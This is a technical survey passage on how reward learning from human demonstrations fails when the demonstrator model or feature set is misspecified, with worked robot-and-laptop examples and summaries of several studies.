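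By this standard, the action-level Boltzmann model is the most robust of the three and perfect optimality the least. The condition for the Boltzmann model allows many kinds of error, but the short-sighted demonstrator does not meet it, because their usual action is the wrong one. A person who follows the soft Bellman equations can also fail to meet it. Suppose that on the earlier road map the direct road costs 1.0 and the two routes beyond the shared road cost 1.1 each. This person takes the shared road 64 per cent of the time, and an action-level learner would wrongly infer that the shared road leads to a better route.

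The third condition can fail even when a demonstrator takes the best path most often, as the theorem for optimal policies requires. Suppose someone with a true θ of 1.5 takes the near path 45 per cent of the time, the middle path (the best one) 50 per cent and the wide path 5 per cent. No value of θ produces those percentages, so with this one-parameter cost the third condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Maximum likelihood matches the average closeness and gives θ = 0.21, at which the near path has the lowest cost. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms could do without the third condition when a person never takes some action, but this example shows that the condition can't simply be dropped when the cost has few parameters.

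They also proved that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, unless the designer knows enough about the reward to rule out the counterexamples. The result for the discount factor surprised them, because designers often choose this factor rather arbitrarily. But their definition of robustness is all-or-nothing, so a learner that assumes γ = 0.98 when the true value is 0.97 fails, however little difference the error makes to the robot.

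Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one instead of requiring the two to be equivalent. They call a model ε-robust if the inferred reward always lies within ε of the true one. They object to using the ordinary distance between rewards, as Hong and colleagues did. Doubling a reward function can move it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while two very small reward functions with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

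To compute their preferred distance, they first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and S′-redistribution, which removes the parts that don't affect how it ranks policies. They then scale both rewards to length 1 and halve the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. If we treat the mug example as a single decision, the first step subtracts the average cost of the three paths from each path's cost. The distance between θ = 1.5 and θ = 0.75 is then 0.53, so a distortion that an observer would need dozens of trips to notice produces an error of more than half the maximum.

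Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, whereas Hong and colleagues are optimistic. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different situations. Hong and colleagues tested natural biases on tasks with one unknown number and found that better models of the person gave better estimates. Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function the designer has not ruled out. A designer who can restrict the cost to a few weights and has some idea of the person's biases is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues tested.

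### People who demonstrate in order to teach

Some departures from the Boltzmann model are deliberate. A cook who is showing a beginner how to prepare chicken may wash their hands with exaggerated care, to make it obvious that raw meat must not touch other food. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, give this example and a model of it. (The work itself dates from about 2016.)

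The model has three layers. A person who is simply *doing* the task follows the action-level Boltzmann model, with probabilities P_doing(τ|R). An observer who assumes this applies Bayes' rule and arrives at a posterior P_obs(R|τ). A person who is *showing* the task anticipates the observer's inference and chooses

P_showing(τ|R) ∝ P_obs(R|τ)^α

where α determines how strongly they favour informative demonstrations.

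In the mug example, let θ be 0.5, 1.5 or 3 with equal probability. Someone with θ = 3 who is just doing the task takes the wide path 49 per cent of the time. If they are trying to show their θ to a learner, with α = 5, they take it 90 per cent of the time, because it is the best evidence for a high θ. A maximum-likelihood learner that models the person as just doing the task, and that can choose any value of θ, would estimate θ at about 8 from many such demonstrations. It would pick the right path in this kitchen but greatly overestimate how far the person would go out of their way to protect a laptop.

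A learner can infer much more from a demonstration if it correctly assumes that the demonstrator is teaching. After one demonstration of the middle path, the Boltzmann learner gives θ = 1.5 a probability of 36 per cent. A learner that assumes the showing model gives it 74 per cent, because a teacher with a different θ would probably have chosen a different path. The higher probability is unjustified if the person was just carrying coffee, since someone with θ = 3 who is not teaching takes the middle path 40 per cent of the time.

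Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In their first experiment, 59 online participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half were told to reach the goal, and half to show a partner where it was. Where the model predicted a difference, participants who were showing a partner the goal took the less ambiguous route on 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

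In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid on which tiles of three colours could each be safe or dangerous. Participants who were showing the task went out of their way to step on safe coloured tiles and often walked in loops over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those doing the task. A standard maximum-likelihood algorithm, which did not model teaching, recovered the true rewards better from the showing group's demonstrations.

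This systematic departure from the Boltzmann model helped a learner with the wrong model. Ho and colleagues made that easier by not allowing any coloured tile to have a positive weight. Without this constraint, the algorithm could have inferred that someone who walks in circles over orange tiles likes orange, when they only meant to show that orange is safe.

### Learning biases along with preferences

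*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer can use robustness theorems to work out how much misspecification to remove before trusting the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a demonstrator's biases cannot be learned from behaviour alone. If they are right, the designer cannot remove the misspecification just by learning the biases from the same demonstrations.

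A person can be described as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the *planner* p is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because some planner ignores its input and outputs π. If every reward function is possible, then whatever the robot does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest loss any policy could incur.

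Observing the person in more environments does not help here, though it resolved much of the ambiguity in the ferry example. Someone who perceives closeness as half its true value and has θ = 1.5 behaves the same way in every kitchen as someone who perceives it accurately and has θ = 0.75.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. For someone who always takes the middle path, three of the simplest pairs are:

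- a person who wants nothing and takes the middle path regardless;
- a person whose only wish is to perform exactly the actions they perform, and who succeeds;
- a person who wants to avoid exactly those actions, and who always picks the worst option by their own standards.

None of these pairs is plausible, but each takes only a few more lines of code than the policy itself. No pair can be much shorter than the policy, since running the planner on the reward reproduces it. A realistic description of human wants and biases is longer. Any such description also has an opposite that is almost as short, in which the person wants the opposite things and fails to get them. The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry, since changing the signs of both β and the cost leaves every probability unchanged.

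The part about simplicity is not a full proof, because it relies on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has precisely defined. The argument also allows inference with extra assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning claims about the person's reward or planner that observation cannot supply. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and so must share some of these assumptions. Requiring β to be positive is one, and it rules out the person who fails at everything.

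A stronger assumption is that the person has one of a few known biases. Evans and colleagues, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, inferred preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases of any form in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues assumed that the person is close to noisily rational and that the learner can first study the planner on tasks with known rewards.

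The second assumption would solve the problem in the mug example. If the robot knows that θ is 1.5 in one task and sees the person act as though it were 0.75, it can infer that they perceive closeness as half what it is and correct for this in other tasks, provided the bias carries over. In practice, the gain over assuming a Boltzmann person was very limited. Chan and colleagues report that Rohin Shah's team blamed this on using a neural network as the planner, which was more brittle than exact planning. Hong and colleagues take the result to show that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

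The feasible reward sets of Kim and colleagues require a limit on the person's shortfall but no model of the bias. The person who sees closeness halved incurs a true cost that is on average 0.24 above the lowest. With a limit of 0.25, the demonstrations are compatible with any θ from 0.55 to 1.54, a range that includes the true value but does not settle the choice between the near and middle paths. With a limit of 0.2, the range shrinks to 0.67 to 1.25 and excludes the true value. With a limit of 0.1, no value of θ is compatible with the demonstrations, so the designer at least learns that the person is less reliable than expected.

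## Costs that the robot's features cannot express

A robot can learn the wrong cost even from a person with no biases if it doesn't measure something the person cares about. Researchers call this problem *hypothesis-space misspecification*, because the person's true cost is not among the costs (the hypotheses) that the robot can represent. Maximum likelihood then returns whichever of those costs fits the demonstrations best, even if the fit is poor.

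Suppose the robot in the mug example records only length, so that a path costs w times its length, with β = 1. The person demonstrates the middle path. The best w makes the model's average length equal to 1.5, which requires 0.5 P(near) = P(wide):

0.5 exp(−w) = exp(−2.5w), so w = (log 2)/1.5 ≈ 0.46

At this weight, the near, middle and wide paths have probabilities of 43.6, 34.6 and 21.8 per cent. The person accepted extra length to protect the laptop, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent to length and choose almost at random. The near path has the lowest cost, so the robot carries the coffee right past the laptop.

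More demonstrations of the middle path leave the estimate of w at 0.46 and narrow a Bayesian robot's posterior around that value. The near path is best whenever w is positive. Starting from a flat prior that also allows negative values, the robot puts the probability that the near path is best at about 80 per cent after ten demonstrations and 99.7 per cent after a hundred. Keeping the whole posterior doesn't prevent this error, because the posterior covers only costs that depend on length.

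A missing feature also distorts the weights of the remaining features. When ten demonstrations split 2, 6 and 2 over the three paths, the fit gives length a weight of 2.75 with both features but 0.18 without closeness. The shorter paths pass closer to the laptop, so in the estimate the person's dislike of closeness cancels most of their dislike of length. If the longer paths had passed closer to the laptop, the weight on length would have been too high.

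### A low β as a warning

If we leave out closeness and fix the weight on length at 1, the same calculation gives β = 0.46. If we include closeness, β goes to infinity for the same demonstration, as the two free weights did earlier, so removing the feature makes a perfectly consistent person look careless.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this effect into a diagnostic. Their robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, and updates it after each demonstration:

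b′(θ,β) ∝ p(τ | θ,β) b(θ,β)

The method restricts θ to vectors of length 1 to fix the scale of the cost. If some θ explains the demonstration well, the robot's belief concentrates on that θ and a high β. If none does, the belief moves to low values of β. A demonstration that the robot attributes to a very low β hardly changes its belief about θ.

The calculation used 19 values of θ, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 trajectories to approximate the partition function. Bobu and colleagues generated these trajectories by optimising random mixtures of the robot's own features. They acknowledge that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, but say it works well in practice.

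A low β weakens each demonstration's influence but does not remove it. In the length-only example, a robot that estimates β still becomes 99.7 per cent sure that the near path is best, so it also needs a rule for handling a low β. Bobu and colleagues suggest that if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot could stop and ask for clarification, or discard the input.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, with a laptop in between. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right θ with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. Combining all 12 still gave the right θ, but because two people had come too close to the laptop, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one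 of the best demonstrations.

In another test, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Its belief stayed spread over every θ and moved to the lowest values of β, and combining the demonstrations strengthened this result. But when people started the same task from a different position, some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop, because the robot cannot detect a missing feature when a known feature varies along with it.

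The robot can also be uncertain about θ even when it has the right feature. The feature summed the cup's distance from the table over every step, so the best possible motion moved the cup down to the table at once and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration left several values of θ plausible, but all 12 together identified the right one.

### Physical corrections

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it works. The robot then has only moments to update its cost, which is too little time for a joint calculation over θ and β. Bobu and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the person first decides how the trajectory's features should change, then chooses a push that achieves this, preferring pushes that take less effort.

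Let u be the actual push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The Laplace approximation gives a log-likelihood for β of

−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

where λ is the weight on effort and k is the number of components in the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The estimate is therefore high when the push was an efficient way to change the robot's features. For example, if λ = 1 and the robot's only feature is height, a push of 2 down and 0.5 sideways has a wasted effort of 0.25, so β̂ is 4. A push of 0.5 down and 2 sideways, perhaps to straighten the cup, has a wasted effort of 4, so β̂ is 0.25.

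The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push. To calibrate this step, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 more people whose intentions they knew. The robot then makes the usual update to the weights, scaled by that probability:

new θ = old θ − α · P(explained) · (features after the push − features before)

where α is the step size. A robot with a fixed β makes the full update every time. If it knows only about height, it reads every accidental change in height as a preference, even when the person is trying to stop the cup from tilting.

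In a user study, another 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high above the table or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than using a fixed value (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants reported having to undo fewer unintended changes when β was estimated, but they did not rate the robot's understanding of the task significantly higher. That is to be expected, since ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

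### What a low β cannot distinguish

Several different problems can produce the same low β. In each row below, the robot knows only about length and assumes that all three paths are open:

| True situation | Near | Middle | Wide | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person also cares about closeness | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| The person cares only about length but is clumsy | 43.6% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 0.46 |
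| The person cares only about length, but a stool blocks the near path | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |

In the first case, the robot needs a new feature. In the second, its cost function is already correct, and it should take the near path. In the third, it needs a better list of alternatives.

After one demonstration of the middle path, the robot can't tell these cases apart. Repeated demonstrations reveal the clumsy person, whose choices are scattered, but they don't separate the missing feature from the blocked path. To separate those two, the robot has to see the person in another kitchen or ask. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann model itself. A high β doesn't rule out a problem either, since a systematic bias, such as perceiving closeness as half its true value, can leave the fit perfect.

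Duplicates in the robot's sample distort β as well as θ. Adding two more copies of the wide path raises the fitted β from 0.46 to 1.19. A β threshold chosen for one set of samples may therefore be wrong for another. Bobu and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

### Teaching the robot a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a way to teach a robot a feature directly. A person gives a *feature trace* by guiding the robot's arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they start with the arm holding a mug right above the laptop and move the arm away until they are comfortable with the distance.

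Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, explain how a neural network φ learns from these traces. Every state on a trace should have a higher value than the states after it, so a trace with 21 states provides 210 comparisons. The network learns from them with the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

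A second term in the loss pushes the feature's starting values to match across traces, and its final values to match as well. The person never has to assign numerical values to the feature, which people do unreliably.

A low β̂ can prompt the robot to ask for traces. It then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and reuses the original correction to update the weights. This assumes that the person knows what they were trying to correct, which Bobu and colleagues consider fair because the person has just intervened. But if β̂ was low only because the push was clumsy, the robot asks for traces of a feature that doesn't exist.

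In the 2022 paper, people also taught every feature from scratch before giving any demonstrations. The resulting rewards usually generalised better than rewards that a neural network learned directly from the raw state. The advantage was less clear when novices taught the features through a simulator, which the researchers used because of the pandemic.

### Starting with a long list of features

Designers can also try to avoid missing features by listing many candidates in advance, perhaps with the help of a language model. The demonstrations may then say little about some of them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

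p(τ) ∝ exp(−Σ βᵢθᵢfᵢ(τ))

Only the products βᵢθᵢ affect the probabilities. If people pass the laptop at widely varying distances, the product for closeness to the laptop is near zero, and the robot can't tell whether they didn't care about the laptop (θᵢ near zero) or weren't paying attention to it (βᵢ near zero).

Their robot looks for relevant features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It names these features and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, these new demonstrations raised the true reward of the robot's preferred trajectories by 2.1% of the range of rewards in the test set. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 1.8% of the range, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 1.6%. The robot used separate βᵢ values only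 for the demonstrations that followed its explanation, so these figures combine the effects of the explanation and the separate values.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two trajectories the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its questions then tend to be about the poorly taught features. This gave an average of 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten, across 20 simulated settings. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8 per cent.

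These gains depend on a correct diagnosis. If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discards a good estimate and does worse until the person's answers supply a new one. In the accompanying study with 12 people, the better starting belief and an explanation of what to attend to each improved the learned reward, but Merker and colleagues had given the robot the correct diagnosis. Telling people to focus on one feature also means their answers don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the reward rose over the first few questions and then declined. Both papers assume that the list of candidates includes every feature the person cares about, so neither method can discover a missing one.

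### Neural-network costs and overfitting

A neural-network cost, as in guided cost learning, does not need a list of features, but many more costs then fit the demonstrations.

Suppose the length-only robot uses a network that can assign any cost to any length. The network can fit the demonstrations of the middle path by assigning the lowest cost to length 1.5 and high costs to 1.0 and 2.5. The probability of the middle path then approaches 100 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent under the linear cost. The robot takes the middle path in this kitchen, but it would also avoid the shortest path in a kitchen with no laptop. The quality of the fit no longer reveals the problem, because a flexible cost can match the demonstrations with a high β. Testing the network on further demonstrations from the same kitchen wouldn't reveal it either, since the person takes the middle path in those too.

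The more expressive the set of costs, the more varied the demonstrations must be to rule out every wrong cost. Bobu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit on detecting misspecification. Google Maps had millions of trips to learn from, but a household robot may have only ten demonstrations.

One remedy is to tell the network what to ignore. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model decides which of the 19 numbers that describe the state are relevant to it. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the network if the reward changes:

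loss = likelihood loss + λ Σ |r(s with noise in component j) − r(s)|, summing over the irrelevant components j

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but the network would then lose any that the language model had wrongly marked irrelevant. If the instruction is only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and infers what the person was avoiding.

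Hwang and colleagues report up to 15 per cent better performance than earlier methods that combined language with demonstrations, using up to 4.7 times less data. In the simulations, the true rewards depended on five features, such as the distance from the laptop and the orientation of the mug, all of which the robot could work out from the 19 numbers. If a person keeps further from the laptop when the mug is full, but none of the robot's inputs records how full it is, neither a neural network nor a linear cost can learn that preference.
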